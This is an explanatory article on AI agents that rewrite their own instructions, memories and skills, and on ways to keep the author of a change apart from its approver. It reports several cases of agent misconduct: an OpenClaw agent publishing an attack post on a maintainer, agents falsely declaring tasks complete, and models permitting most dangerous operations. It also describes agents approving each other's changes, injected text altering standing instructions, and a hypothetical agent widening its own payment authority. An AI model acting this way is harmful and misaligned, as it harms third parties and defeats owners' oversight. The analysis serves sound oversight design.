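# AI agents that edit their own instructions and skills: how to separate author from approver

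## What agents can rewrite about themselves, and what separation of duties requires

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, which let it take actions such as sending an email, changing a file or running a program. The software around the model, called the harness, assembles the text that the model reads before each step (the context), runs the tools, and stores files between sessions. Many harnesses let the agent write to some of those files, including the ones that contain its instructions. A self-edit is a change that an agent makes to its own instructions, memories or stored procedures.

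Separation of duties is an old rule that whoever makes an important change does not also authorise it. It came out of accounting, and many software teams now follow it when they release code. The rule is harder to apply when an agent edits its own instructions or skills, because the agent both proposes the change and is changed by it. Without a safeguard, the agent also approves the change by saving the file. Engineers and researchers have proposed several ways to separate these roles, and they disagree about how much separation is enough.

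### How a file becomes behaviour

A language model's output depends on its context and its weights, the numbers set during training. An instruction file is part of the context, so editing it changes the probabilities of what the model does next without changing the weights. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) divides an agent's configuration into six components: the model, the prompt and policy settings, persistent memory, tools, orchestration logic and governance constraints. An agent with write access to its own files can change several of these components without retraining the model.

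Researchers can measure the effect of a skill's text directly. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) compares five methods by which agents update a written skill from the record of earlier tasks, all of which leave the model unchanged. At set points, the researchers freeze the skill document and run the agent again without it in the prompt. Apart from run-to-run noise, any difference in score comes from the text.

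OpenClaw is an open-source harness for personal assistants that people run on their own machines. Its documentation page *System prompt* lists the files that the harness pastes into the context on every turn. AGENTS.md holds the operating instructions, SOUL.md the persona, USER.md a description of the owner, TOOLS.md notes on the local set-up, and MEMORY.md a curated long-term memory. Daily notes normally stay on disk until the model searches for them. For skills (stored procedures for particular tasks), the harness shows the model a short list of names, descriptions and file paths, and the model opens a skill's full SKILL.md only when a task calls for it.

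Self-edits take effect at different speeds. A new line in AGENTS.md applies from the next turn, whereas a rewritten skill may go unread for weeks, until someone requests the task it covers. Memory can change more gradually. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, an account by a Northeastern University research group that runs several such agents, describes agents that periodically review their daily notes and add the important parts to MEMORY.md. A remark in a chat can thus become a daily note and then a line of long-term memory, which the model reads at every turn. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, places the first opportunity for control at this point, where temporary context becomes reusable influence, and calls a check there admission control.

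An agent that keeps appending lessons to one of these files can push an older rule out of its own context without deleting it. By default, OpenClaw cuts each file at 12,000 characters and all of them together at 60,000. The full file stays on disk, but the model receives the shortened copy unless it reads the original.

An OpenClaw agent can modify all of these files, including its own operating instructions, as Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) note in *Agents of Chaos*, a two-week study in which twenty researchers tried to break OpenClaw agents. Bau Lab describes the arrangement as having "no compilation step, no schema, no deploy". According to *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), which examines the OpenClaw source code, the developer still decides which files enter the prompt and how much room they get, but the model can write their contents.

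By default, OpenClaw wakes the agent every thirty minutes, even when nobody is talking to it, and has it follow the checklist in HEARTBEAT.md. An agent that edits this file is therefore setting its own future tasks. In practice, Shapira and colleagues found that their agents very rarely did this without explicit instruction and mostly asked their owners what to do. The scheduler was also faulty for part of the study, so it is hard to attribute the finding to the models themselves.

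If a user complains that an agent's messages are too long, the agent might add "keep replies under three sentences" to AGENTS.md. Its replies get shorter, but the warnings it gives before deleting something may get shorter too, because nothing in the file marks the new line as applying only to style. *Persona-Execution Separation* (2026) points out that an agent's persona and its execution instructions are both natural-language context, so editing either one means editing prompt text. A harness that treats the two differently has to make that distinction itself, outside the context.

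The pattern is also common outside OpenClaw. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes the same kind of file-based loading across several frameworks, including the use of CLAUDE.md in coding assistants. Hermes Agent, a harness from the company Nous Research, also has a SOUL.md. According to Nous Research's *context files*, the harness scans the file, trims it to size, and inserts it word for word. Write access varies. In the framework that *EvoAgent* (2026) presents, the memory tool writes directly to long-term memory, but an agent can only propose a change to a skill.

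### The rule, and how software teams apply it

The standard wording for separation of duties comes from *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53, 2020), a catalogue of controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its control AC-5 requires an organisation to identify and document the "duties of individuals requiring separation" and to "define system access authorizations to support separation of duties". The stated purpose is to "reduce the risk of malevolent activity without collusion", meaning that one dishonest person should need an accomplice.

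AC-5 lets the organisation choose which duties to separate. Two further controls apply to changes. CM-3, configuration change control, requires the organisation to decide which types of change to control, review each proposal, approve or disapprove it, and keep a record. NIST's discussion of CM-3 lists the stages, from proposal and justification through testing and review to disposition. An optional enhancement prohibits any change until the designated approvals are received. CM-5 requires the organisation to "define, document, approve, and enforce" restrictions on who can make changes. None of the three base controls states that people may not approve their own changes. An organisation creates that rule by combining the controls, making approval a distinct step, assigning it to a different person, and enforcing the separation through access rights. The closest NIST comes to stating this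 rule is dual authorization, an enhancement to CM-5 that requires two qualified individuals to approve and implement a change.

A developer who wants to change an online shop's payment page opens a pull request, which bundles the proposed code with a description of what it does and why. Automated tests run on the code, and a second developer reviews it. Hosting services such as GitHub can block the merge until that reviewer approves. The new version then goes to a small share of customers, and to the rest only if errors do not rise (a staged rollout). If errors do rise, the team restores the previous version (a rollback). This requires having kept that version, and NIST also has an enhancement on retaining earlier configurations. P-SSCRM's *G.3.2 Separation of duties*, part of a framework for software supply-chain risk, applies the same logic to outsiders and suggests denying contracted developers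 the privilege to promote their own code to production.

OpenClaw's developers work this way on their part of the prompt. They commit snapshots of some of the prompts the harness produces, and an automated check flags any drift, so a prompt change and its matching snapshot go in the same pull request. The files in an agent's workspace steer the same model through the same context window, but changes to them go through none of these steps.

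### Four roles in any change

The shop example has more roles than author and reviewer. A proposer writes the change, which alters the behaviour of a subject. An approver lets the change persist. Someone also sets the criteria by deciding which tests count, what the reviewer should look for, and how many extra errors are too many. People tend to forget this last role because in a well-run release the criteria were in place long before the change.

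| Role | Ordinary software release | Self-edit with no gate |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer | A developer | The agent, under its current instructions |
| Subject | The product | The same agent |
| Approver | A second developer | The same agent, by saving the file |
| Sets the criteria | The organisation, in advance | Often nobody; sometimes the same agent |

A gate is a check outside the agent that determines whether a self-edit may persist. Adding one changes the third row. The fourth row needs separate attention, because a gate with trivial criteria lets nearly everything through. One method in *Beyond Endpoint Performance* saves a rewritten skill document if it is not blank and differs from the old one, without checking whether the rewrite helps.

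Some designs put the fourth role out of the agent's reach. In Lonkar's scheme, the mechanism that generates candidate changes can explore freely but has no control over the audit. The metrics and tolerated losses are set before anyone sees a result, and a high task score cannot make up for a failed governance check. The system in *Infinity Machine* (2026), a research agent that edits its own harness, never gives the agent access to the scoring code or the hidden test data. Outside its autonomous mode, an evaluator that an agent proposes takes effect only after a human approves it. Criteria protected from the agent in this way still have to be written well. *Infinity Machine* reports that two of the verifiers the human operator had written turned out to be exploitable and stayed so for a full iteration.

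### When one party holds two roles

The first kind of collapse, the familiar one, occurs when the same party proposes and approves a change. Every treatment of separation of duties forbids this, and the versions for AI systems keep the prohibition almost unchanged. *ContextNest* (2026), which deals with the documents that organisations feed to agents, states the rule as an inequality. For any version v with author α(v), the party that publishes the draft of v must satisfy principal ≠ α(v). The system enforces this in its programming interface, where a misbehaving client cannot get around it. *L3M* (2026), which presents a harness for agents that extend themselves, states the rule more broadly, saying that no party that can author an effect may also authorise it. In that harness, an agent may edit a Makefile (a file of build commands), but only a human can bless the result. The blessing is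 a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the exact bytes the human read, so any later edit cancels it.

An agent's own instructions are a weak substitute for the missing approver. A line in AGENTS.md might tell the agent to ask before changing anything important, but the agent can edit that file, and such lines are weak even when nobody edits them. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) gave three language models a system prompt that required explicit approval before any dangerous action, then had each model judge 150 cases five times. Overall, the models permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations. The cases were shell commands and file deletions, not self-edits, so the figure does not carry over directly, but the weakness does because the rule is only text in the context in both situations. Jing also cites an industry analysis warning that agents, unlike humans,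 can approve their own requests by routing them through one another. Two accounts with different names satisfy the inequality in *ContextNest*, but it is harder to establish whether they are two separate parties.

The other problem arises when the agent proposing a change is also the agent being changed. This problem remains even when a separate, honest human approves the change, which fully satisfies the classical separation-of-duties rule.

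One problem is that the agent writes the justification expected under CM-3 for its own edit. Human developers also describe their own changes, but reviewers can check those descriptions against the code and against error reports from customers and servers. For a self-edit, the agent also supplies much of the other evidence, including the account of what went wrong, the memory notes about earlier attempts and the summary of the trial. Shapira and colleagues report several cases in which agents declared a task complete when the state of the underlying system contradicted them. Even without any deceit, a reviewer who approves "I kept forgetting to check the calendar, so I added a rule" may be approving a repair for a fault that never occurred. The reviewer also cannot tell from reading one English sentence how it will affect a model's behaviour across a thousand tasks, and so has to rely on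 the agent's explanation more than on a description of code.

The remaining problem is that each approved edit influences later proposals. Once the reviewer approves an edit, it takes effect from the next turn, and the agent proposes its next edit while reading its situation through text that its earlier version wrote. According to Lonkar, one difference from ordinary model selection is that a change can alter the mechanism that will later produce the evidence, for example what the agent retrieves or how it formats output for an evaluator. An edit that makes the agent record fewer of its failures will make every later edit look better justified.

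Small losses can also add up over successive edits. If a reviewer compares each version with the previous one and tolerates a drop of one percentage point in some ability the agent is supposed to keep, the agent may have lost twenty points after twenty approvals, even though each approval followed the rule. Lonkar proposes that each change must beat the current version on at least one declared objective, while every protected ability is compared with a fixed reference version. The total tolerated loss then grows only when someone deliberately replaces the reference. This is a sensible fix, but Lonkar tested it only in a statistical simulation, not on a real agent.

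### What release controls assume about the author

Release controls grew up around human authors and rely on facts about them that nobody needed to write down.

NIST enforces AC-5 through account management, access control and identity management, on the understanding that an account stands for a person whose identity does not change. An agent's account can stay the same while the agent behind it changes. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this a moving target, because an organisation grants authority to one configuration and the next call may come from an entity with materially different capabilities. One remedy it considers is to bind the credentials to a fingerprint of the whole configuration (system prompt, model, tools, memory), so that any change voids them and forces a new authorisation. This looks burdensome for an agent that takes notes all day, because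 each note changes its memory and therefore the fingerprint. Someone would have to decide which changes should void the credentials, which is the admission problem again.

NIST's dual authorization holds the two people who approve and implement a change accountable for it, and the catalogue recommends rotating the duty among people to make collusion harder. An agent can't be held accountable in the same way, because it has no job or professional reputation to lose. Shapira and colleagues use "responsibility" to mean only human and institutional accountability, which seems right, but this leaves open which person is accountable for a line that no human wrote or read. The owner who set up the agent is the obvious candidate, but may never have opened the file that contains the line.

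Finally, separation of duties assumes that a change does not alter its author. A developer who ships a bad payment page still has the same judgement afterwards and can see her mistake in the error reports. The assumption was never perfect, since people learn from their work and a manager can rewrite the rules that govern his own bonus. NIST guards against a closely related problem when it asks that the staff who administer access controls not also administer the audit, since they could otherwise widen their own access and erase the traces. In human organisations such cases are exceptions that call for a special rule, but every edit an agent makes to its own instructions or skills alters its author.

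Current practice and research offer five ways to handle agents' edits to their own instructions and skills. The first is to let the agent edit freely and undo mistakes afterwards, which requires someone to keep the earlier versions and notice the damage. The second is to have a person read and approve each change before it persists. The third is to let a testing and staging procedure decide. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026), for instance, the agent proposes updates and an external runtime controls which ones persist, partly by rerunning recorded tasks under the new rule. The fourth is to have a second model review what the first proposes. In *L3M*, one model proposes a risky call and another, which has no tools, judges it. The fifth is to limit the agent's authority. The harness fixes the grant, which is the set of actions the agent can take,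 and the agent cannot widen it whatever its instructions say.

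## Letting agents edit freely and undoing mistakes afterwards

The most permissive arrangement lets an agent save changes to its own files immediately and leaves the owner to restore an earlier version if a change turns out badly. OpenClaw's persona file encourages this arrangement. The AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), a copy of a blog post by the software maintainer Scott Shambaugh, includes the full SOUL.md of one OpenClaw agent. The file ends with "This file is yours to evolve. As you learn who you are, update it." A few lines earlier, it includes the condition "If you change this file, tell the user" and gives the reason that the file is the agent's soul, "and they should know".

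Under this policy, which might be called edit and notify, the agent can edit its instructions and skills without permission, but the owner should hear about each change and can reverse it. Shambaugh notes that OpenClaw's default file already contains an invitation to self-edit, so an owner who has never thought about the question has adopted at least the editing half of the policy.

### Why let the agent edit first

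The main argument for letting agents edit freely is that human attention does not scale to a team of agents. Agent Teams' article *Agents That Rewrite Their Own Instructions* argues this from experience. An AI agent wrote it about its own team of eight agents, which is trying to build a business. Within a few weeks, a gap opened between the agents' briefs (their written instructions) and the work they had to do. With fixed briefs, a person has to notice each gap, diagnose it and change the configuration. One person can do that for one agent, but hardly for a team that runs several sessions a day. If each of eight agents ran three sessions a day and made two edits per session, the owner would have 48 changes to read every day, which would take more than an hour and a half at two minutes each.

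Most edits are also small, and often the user has in effect approved them already. If someone tells an assistant to remember that she prefers short answers, asking her to approve the resulting note would only waste her time. Unlike a model's weights, the files are short and in ordinary language, so she can read them, compare two versions line by line and restore the old one.

Leaving the instructions fixed causes problems too, because an agent that cannot revise its procedures repeats the same mistakes in every session. The agent that wrote the Agent Teams article kept offering its human three options and asking him to choose, although its brief authorized it to decide. It recorded the lesson in the memory file it reads at the start of each session, but nearly repeated the mistake in the next one. By its own account, the habit began to fade only in the third session after the feedback. Later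 it rewrote its brief, because it had been doing all the research and writing itself when it was supposed to coordinate the other agents. In the new brief, it barred itself from web searches and drafting, and added a warning about its tendency to turn every analysis into an action plan.

Both examples support the claim that agents benefit from instructions they can revise. They less strongly support the claim that people need not pay attention, because the human spotted the fault both times, once by objecting to the constant deferring and once by asking whether the agent was using its subagents. The article also has no comparison with a team whose instructions stayed fixed, and the agent judged its own improvement.

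Suppose that checking an edit in advance takes *c* minutes, that a fraction *p* of edits are harmful, and that each harmful edit does damage equivalent to *d* minutes of lost work before anyone notices and takes *r* minutes to repair. Even if the advance check caught every harmful edit, free editing would lose less time whenever *p*(*d* + *r*) < *c*. With two-minute checks and one harmful edit in fifty, damage and repair together would have to average less than 100 minutes. The value of *p* has to be measured, while *d* and *r* depend on how the harness stores its files and on what the agent can do before someone notices.

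Agent Teams proposes a reversibility rule to limit those two drawbacks. The agent may make a change alone if it can undo it in its next session, and otherwise it must ask. It must also record every modification and the reason for it in a journal, and it may not change its core purpose. These limits are sensible, but the article recommends writing them into the agent's brief, which is the first file on its list of those the agent may modify.

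### What an undo needs

The owner can undo a bad edit only if the harness has kept the earlier text. She also needs to know which changes the agent made, or she will throw out her own instructions along with the agent's. And she needs to know which earlier version worked, since the version just before the last edit may already contain the fault.

Version-control software such as git can keep earlier versions, but it can show who wrote each line only if the agent and the owner save their changes under different names. It cannot identify which version is known good, because that is established by testing or long satisfactory use.

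Some products do not keep the earlier text. Gumloop, a company that hosts agents, deletes a skill's old files when an agent updates the skill, according to its help page *Skills Don't Have Version History* (7 April 2026). Gumloop wrote that there was "no version history, no undo, and no rollback", and described this as a deliberate choice that keeps skills simple.

Gumloop suggests several workarounds. Users can download a copy of the skill beforehand or keep the master version somewhere else. They can also switch off skill editing, but the switch applies to every skill the agent has. To protect only some skills, they can name them as locked in the system prompt. Gumloop says that the platform does not enforce this, but calls the method reliable in practice. If an agent has damaged a skill and nobody has a backup, the user can ask the agent to reconstruct the old version from the conversation,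 provided it is still open, but the agent that made the mistake is then the only source for what the skill used to contain.

NanoClaw, another agent harness, controls some changes strictly and others very loosely. According to its documentation as of October 2026, installing software packages and adding an MCP server (a program that gives the agent new tools) always need approval. An administrator receives a card with the details and the agent's reason, and nothing changes until someone approves the request. Approved changes go into a configuration file that the agent cannot write to, and the owner can review them all with one command.

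The agent's memory and standing instructions have no such protection. The agent edits these files directly. According to the documentation, the edits "have no approval trail" and the folder containing the files is not a git repository. To reverse a change, the owner has to correct the file by hand or restore it from her own backups.

NanoClaw's reason for its two gates is that a prompt-injected agent, one that follows instructions planted in something it has read, would ask for this kind of extra capability. But planted text could just as well lead the agent to add a line to its own standing instructions, and nobody would be asked to approve that. Treating the two differently makes sense if new tools are much more dangerous than new instructions. The best-known case of an OpenClaw agent doing harm is a reason to doubt this, because the agent used only tools that its operator had deliberately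 given it.

### MJ Rathbun, February 2026

MJ Rathbun was an OpenClaw agent with its own GitHub account. Its anonymous operator had set it to find and fix bugs in open-source scientific software. In February 2026 the agent submitted a change to matplotlib, a Python charting library, and Shambaugh, one of the library's maintainers, rejected it. The agent researched him and published a post of about 1,100 words attacking him. Willison (2026), writing on 12 February, quoted its accusation, "Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib". By then the agent had published an apology, but it was still active across other projects.

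The activity record suggests that the agent was running by itself. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, an earlier post on his blog, The Shamblog, Shambaugh plotted the account's GitHub activity and found that it continued for 59 hours without a break, with the attack eight hours in. He asked whoever ran the agent to come forward, because "we need to see the history of its SOUL.md document".

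The operator came forward and described the project as a kind of social experiment. The agent had instructions to create and manage its own scheduled reminders, and to keep a blog so the operator could read about its work without getting messages. When it reported a comment on its code, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before publication. After the agent reported the angry reactions, the operator's only correction was "you should act more professional". According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, it remains unclear why the operator left the agent running for another six days.

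The agent's SOUL.md began "You're not a chatbot. You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" Later headings included "Have strong opinions", "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech". Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was. It plainly described a combative character and used none of the usual tricks for getting a model past its safety training.

It is not known which of these lines, if any, the agent wrote. In a passage that a Hacker News commenter quotes, the operator picks out "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" as particularly interesting, but "cannot tell you which specific model iteration introduced or modified" some of the lines. The operator assumes that the file drifted after the agent joined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but does not attribute any particular line to the agent.

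Misspellings such as "Your a" and "1st ammendment" suggest that a human wrote some lines, while others resemble a model's prose. Some of the text probably came from a template instead. AZ Computer Guru's *SOUL.md* (2026), a third party's copy of what appears to be OpenClaw's template, begins "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." and includes "Have opinions." At some point "becoming someone" became "important" and "opinions" became strong opinions, but no public record shows who made those changes.

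Shambaugh gives a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, 20% that the operator directed it, and 5% that a human wrote everything and there was no agent. The 75% includes both the case where the operator wrote SOUL.md and the case where the agent had rewritten it, so it is not an estimate of how likely self-editing was. He thinks the operator most likely supplied several lines and the agent added to them. The agent's own account of the file is unclear: "I wrote this. Or maybe it was written for me." The copy of SOUL.md that the agent published is also missing the last several lines, including the invitation to update the file.

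The case is a poor test of whether self-editing makes agents aggressive, since the agent may never have edited the file. It is more useful for judging edit and notify. Shambaugh counts the instruction to tell the user about edits as some evidence that the operator wrote the file, presumably because an agent that followed it would have reported its own edits. But the agent could have edited the file without reporting it, or reported it to an operator who paid no attention. A dated history with separate names for agent and operator would have shown within minutes who wrote the file. Without one, even an operator who wanted to undo the drift would not have known which version to restore.

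### Why restoring a file may not restore the agent

Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, argues that even if the operator had kept such a history and restored an early, milder SOUL.md, the agent might still have behaved much as it did before the restore. The paper divides an agent into five layers: pretraining, post-training (which shapes the model's default behaviour and what it refuses), self-narrative (files such as SOUL.md), memory, and weight changes made while the agent is in use. An agent that can only write to its files can alter the self-narrative and the memory.

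Tallam scores each layer from 0 to 1 on how often it changes (*μ*), how strongly it affects the agent's later behaviour (*c*), how easily someone can reverse a change (*r*) and how visible it is (*o*). The difficulty of governing a layer is then

*g* = *μc*(1 − *r*) / (*o* + *ε*),

where *ε* is a small constant, set at 0.05, that keeps the result finite when a layer is almost invisible. The self-narrative changes constantly, but it is fully visible (*o* = 1.00) and almost fully reversible (*r* = 0.95), so its *g* is only 0.02. Memory is harder to read for its effects (*o* = 0.55) and much harder to reverse (*r* = 0.35), and its *g* is 0.61. Tallam chose these values for illustration, so the gap between them is not a measurement. The formula does show where the disagreement lies. Tallam grants that instruction files are easy to read and restore, which is a large part of the case for free editing,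 but denies that the same holds for what the agent remembers.

The two layers also affect each other. A changed self-description alters what the agent notices and stores, and the stored notes keep influencing the agent after someone restores the old description. Tallam calls this the ratchet problem. Restoring the file becomes less effective the longer the owner waits.

To test this, Tallam gave GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, a self-description that was either careful and open about uncertainty or decisive and sparing with caveats. In two of the four conditions, the model also had memories. It had collected these from messages by users who praised speed, while it had the decisive description. In every condition, the model answered five questions about risky decisions, such as whether to pay a suspicious invoice, and a larger model scored the answers from 1 to 7.

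| Condition | Self-description | Memories | Decisive style | Awareness of uncertainty | Fit with current description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Careful | None | 2.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edit only | Decisive | None | 7.0 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Edit and memory | Decisive | Kept | 7.0 | 3.8 | 7.0 |
| Reverted | Careful | Kept | 5.4 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

The edit raised the score for decisive style by 5.0 points, from 2.0 to 7.0. After the revert, the score was still 3.4 points above the control, so 68% of the change survived (3.4 / 5.0 = 0.68). Tallam calls this share the hysteresis ratio. The revert had restored the careful self-description to the model's context, but the model's answers no longer matched it.

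A model that stays brisk after the revert may be doing what its users asked, since one of the messages it could store was "please remember that for this team, speed and momentum matter more than completeness". No condition gave the model the same messages under the careful description, so the experiment cannot show how much of the remaining effect came from the edited file and how much from the users. The experiment also used one model and only five tasks, and Tallam calls it a narrow proof of concept.

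A follow-up pilot tested two small models, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, on ten tasks with three runs of each. Tallam measured numerically how much each answer differed in meaning from the control's answer to the same task, rather than using a model as judge. The ratio was 0.78 for GPT-4o mini and 0.80 for Claude Haiku 4.5, which looks like a replication.

The raw distances are less convincing. The OpenAI model's answers were 0.153 away from the control with the edited description and no memories, and 0.149 away after the revert. For the Anthropic model, the corresponding distances were 0.130 and 0.145. The memories in this pilot were also a fixed set of 50 general technical questions and answers prepared in advance, so no agent had formed them under the edited description. The result may show only that 50 extra items in the context change how a model answers. Tallam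 concedes that the pilot cannot rule this out, and plans a larger study of 2,700 answers with two further conditions, one that restores the description and clears the memory and another that adds neutral filler text.

The experiments support the ratchet only weakly, and the way these harnesses store things is a better argument for it. An agent that pays bills for a small firm might have memory files like OpenClaw's. On day 1 the owner complains that it asks too many questions, so the agent adds a rule to AGENTS.md: "Pay invoices from known suppliers without asking." On day 2 it pays the printer and records in its daily notes that no confirmation was needed. On day 3 it pays a courier that the firm has used once, and lists the courier as a known supplier. On day 4 it reviews its notes and adds a line to MEMORY.md: "The owner does not want to be asked about routine payments." On day 5 it writes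 a skill for month-end payments, with no confirmation step. On day 6 the owner notices the payment to the courier, finds the rule in AGENTS.md and deletes it.

AGENTS.md is now identical to the version before day 1. But the harness still pastes the line from MEMORY.md into the context at every turn, where it looks like a fact about the owner rather than a consequence of the deleted rule. If she searches the files for the rule's wording, she will find nothing, because the agent paraphrased it. She might test the agent with one invoice, see it ask for confirmation, and conclude that she has fixed the problem. But the agent won't read the skill until the end of the month, and then it will pay everything on the list.

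Deleting the rule on the evening of day 1 would have been enough. Tallam concludes that review has to keep pace with the deepest layer that is changing. Here, that means she has to read the memory every day, which removes much of the saving in attention that made free editing attractive.

### Restoring everything at once

The owner could have undone more than the rule if the harness had saved a snapshot of all the agent's files before day 1. Restoring that snapshot would also have removed the memory line and the skill.

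This is a good reply, and Tallam's own paper supports it. Unlike a human employee who has picked up a bad habit, an agent can be reset, because the model keeps nothing from one call to the next. Everything the agent has learned since its release is in what the harness sends. Tallam notes that if someone restores the old description and empties the memory, the harness sends the model exactly the same input as in the control condition. The agent then behaves as it did at the start, apart from randomness in how the model picks its words.

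The snapshot has to include everything that shapes the agent's behaviour. Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson* counts seven standing files in OpenClaw, so restoring only SOUL.md leaves the other six untouched, along with the daily notes and the skills. The agent MJ Rathbun had created its own scheduled reminders, which could have kept triggering work after a restore. Its operator also switched between several models, and the same files can produce different behaviour with a different model.

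A full restore also deletes things the owner wanted to keep. If she told the agent on day 3 that the firm had changed its bank, that note disappears. A harness could reduce the loss by marking each memory with the version of the instructions the agent was using when it wrote it. She could then review only the entries from days 1 to 6, but she would still need to know that the trouble began on day 1. If the agent's behaviour worsens gradually through many small edits, there may be no obvious date to go back to.

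A snapshot also doesn't reverse what the agent has already done. The courier has the money, and the restored agent no longer has its notes of what it paid on days 2 to 5. If the invoices are still in the inbox and the agent has no other record of the payments, it may pay them again. The owner would have to update the restored memory by hand, and the original objection to checking edits in advance was that it required that kind of attention.

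In the MJ Rathbun case, the agent damaged Shambaugh's reputation. According to the operator's post, as quoted by a commenter in another Hacker News thread, the agent ran in a "completely sandboxed VM" (a virtual machine walled off from the operator's own data) with none of the operator's accounts. A snapshot of that machine could have restored the agent, but not Shambaugh's reputation. The attack was still online after the agent had apologised, and deleting it would not have undone the damage because other people had already read and quoted it.

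The Agent Teams rule that an agent may make any change it can undo in its next session has the same weakness. The rule about known suppliers was a single line that the agent could have deleted at any time, so it would have passed. The test is whether someone can reverse the edit, but the larger risk is often what the agent does while the edit is in force. Some harnesses, including *L3M*, keep an undo journal, but getting money back from a courier still depends on the courier. Free editing is easiest to defend for an agent that formats reports or drafts replies for its owner to send, because she can correct almost everything that happens before she discovers a bad edit. It is much harder to defend for an agent that can pay or publish on its own while its owner checks on it once a week.

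## Requiring a person to approve each change

With prior approval, the agent may write any change, but the change has no effect until a person accepts it. In the invoice example, the owner would have seen the rule "Pay invoices from known suppliers without asking" before it took effect and could have rejected it on day 1. She would then have had no payment to recover and no memory line or month-end skill to find.

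One reason to have the agent's owner approve each change is that an edit to the agent's instructions alters how the agent will judge its next edit but leaves her judgement as it was. Other people can also hold her to account. *ContextNest* bases its approval rules on the principle that humans remain accountable for what agents do with the documents they read, and it records who approved each version so that someone can answer for it. The owner also knows what the agent is for. The rule about known suppliers would do well in any test that counts paid invoices or interruptions avoided. But she knows that she was complaining about questions over the stationery order and never meant to give up control of payments to a courier the firm had used once. She may not have put that into words until she saw the proposed rule.

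Approving each change takes up the owner's attention. The team of eight agents in the previous section would send its owner 48 changes a day, and people who see many requests tend to approve them with little scrutiny. The AI company Anthropic found that users of its coding agent approved roughly 93% of permission prompts. An approval step must therefore at least ensure that the change the person accepts is the one that takes effect.

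### From a proposal to a saved skill

EvoAgent is a framework for an assistant that helps companies with foreign trade. When someone starts a review of a finished session, a separate agent reads the conversation and may suggest a new skill or a change to an existing one. According to *EvoAgent*, the skill tool in the current release lets agents only read skills and submit proposals, which can create a skill, update it, or replace an exact fragment of its text.

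The server checks the agent's proposed change, stores it, and shows the user every file it would write. The agent gets back only a receipt. If the user confirms, the server applies its stored copy and ignores any text that arrives with the confirmation, so nobody can swap in a different version after the user has read the first one.

The server also rejects a stale proposal, meaning one the agent made before the skill last changed. Suppose the agent proposes a new version of the skill for writing quotations on Monday, and on Tuesday the user adds the line "Never quote below cost without asking me." If she accepted Monday's proposal on Wednesday, the update could overwrite her line unless she noticed it was missing. EvoAgent therefore rejects the update, and it does the same if another write arrives while she is confirming. The harness also updates a counter each time the agent uses a skill,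 but this does not make a proposal stale. If it did, a proposal to change a frequently used skill would usually become stale before anyone could read it.

EvoAgent keeps one previous version of each skill, so the user can undo only the latest change or deletion. If she accepts a harmful change to a skill on Monday and a harmless one on Wednesday, the saved copy already contains the harmful change.

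The workflow passes 55 unit tests, which check that the mechanism behaves as designed. Neither these tests nor the framework's headline result shows whether users catch bad proposals. In that result, GPT-5.2 scored about 28% higher with EvoAgent than on its own. *EvoAgent* reports that this experiment used an earlier business version and that GPT-5.2 judged its own answers.

A larger gap is that the reviewing agent writes to long-term memory without confirmation. Its instructions limit it to explicit and reliable information, and it needs the user's approval for any correction to her profile that goes beyond what she has said. But a model could easily regard "The owner does not want to be asked about routine payments" as something she had said. In the invoice example, EvoAgent would have shown the owner the month-end skill on day 5, but it might well have saved the memory line on day 4 without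 asking her. NanoClaw has the same gap. Both harnesses require approval for the changes that look most like software, but not for the notes that the agent will later read as facts.

### An approver who is not the author

In EvoAgent, any user can approve proposals for her own assistant. ContextNest is meant for organisations, where it matters which person approves. It stores documents in a collection called a vault. A vault can hold policies, manuals, prompts and personas, which define how an agent behaves. Each document is either a draft or published, and agents normally receive only published ones.

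The system decides who may publish a draft by looking for a steward, a person or other account holder responsible for part of the vault. It checks for a steward of the document, then of its folder, then of one of its tags, and finally of the whole vault, stopping at the first match. The steward must be a Reviewer, since Viewers can only read and Editors can only read and edit. Even a Reviewer cannot publish her own draft, because the principal must differ from the draft's author (principal ≠ *α*(*v*)). The principal is whoever the system recognises as acting, usually identified by an email address. *ContextNest* calls this rule Proposition 2, but it is a requirement that the software imposes, not a result to be proved.

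The rule applies to each version, so reviewers cannot approve their own edits. Suppose a customer-service agent drafts a new persona that is firmer about refunds, and Dana is the Reviewer for that folder. She can publish the draft unchanged. If she rewrites a paragraph and saves the result, she becomes the author of the new version, and someone else has to publish it.

However, ContextNest records only one author per version. If the agent saves a draft that includes a paragraph Dana dictated, ContextNest records the agent as the author, so Dana can approve her own words. *ContextNest* lists recording authorship by section as a planned feature.

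The rule is also off by default. A new vault is "ungoverned", so the system approves every document as soon as it is created. *ContextNest* considers this suitable for personal vaults, among other cases, because the author and the consumer are the same. That reasoning fails once an agent can write to the vault. It could create a persona, have it approved automatically, and read it as an instruction in its next session. Switching to governed mode takes one line of configuration, but the owner has to know that the switch is needed.

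The rule that the author and approver must differ also doesn't require the approver to be human. Agents use a vault through a server that includes a tool for publishing drafts, subject to the stewardship checks. If an organisation gave two agents the Reviewer role, each could publish the other's drafts without breaking the rule. An organisation that wants a person to decide has to reserve the role for people, much as the *L3M* harness reserves its blessing for a human.

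### Where the harness enforces approval

In its first open-source release, EvoAgent enforced the user's confirmation of a new skill only in the front end, the part of the program that draws the screen. With a front-end check, the screen shows the proposed skill and sends the request to save it only after the user clicks a button. This prevents accidental saves, but the server will accept the same request from anything else that can send it, such as a script, a faulty copy of the interface, or an agent with a suitable tool. *EvoAgent* describes how the current release moved the check to the server and removed the agents' ability to write skills.

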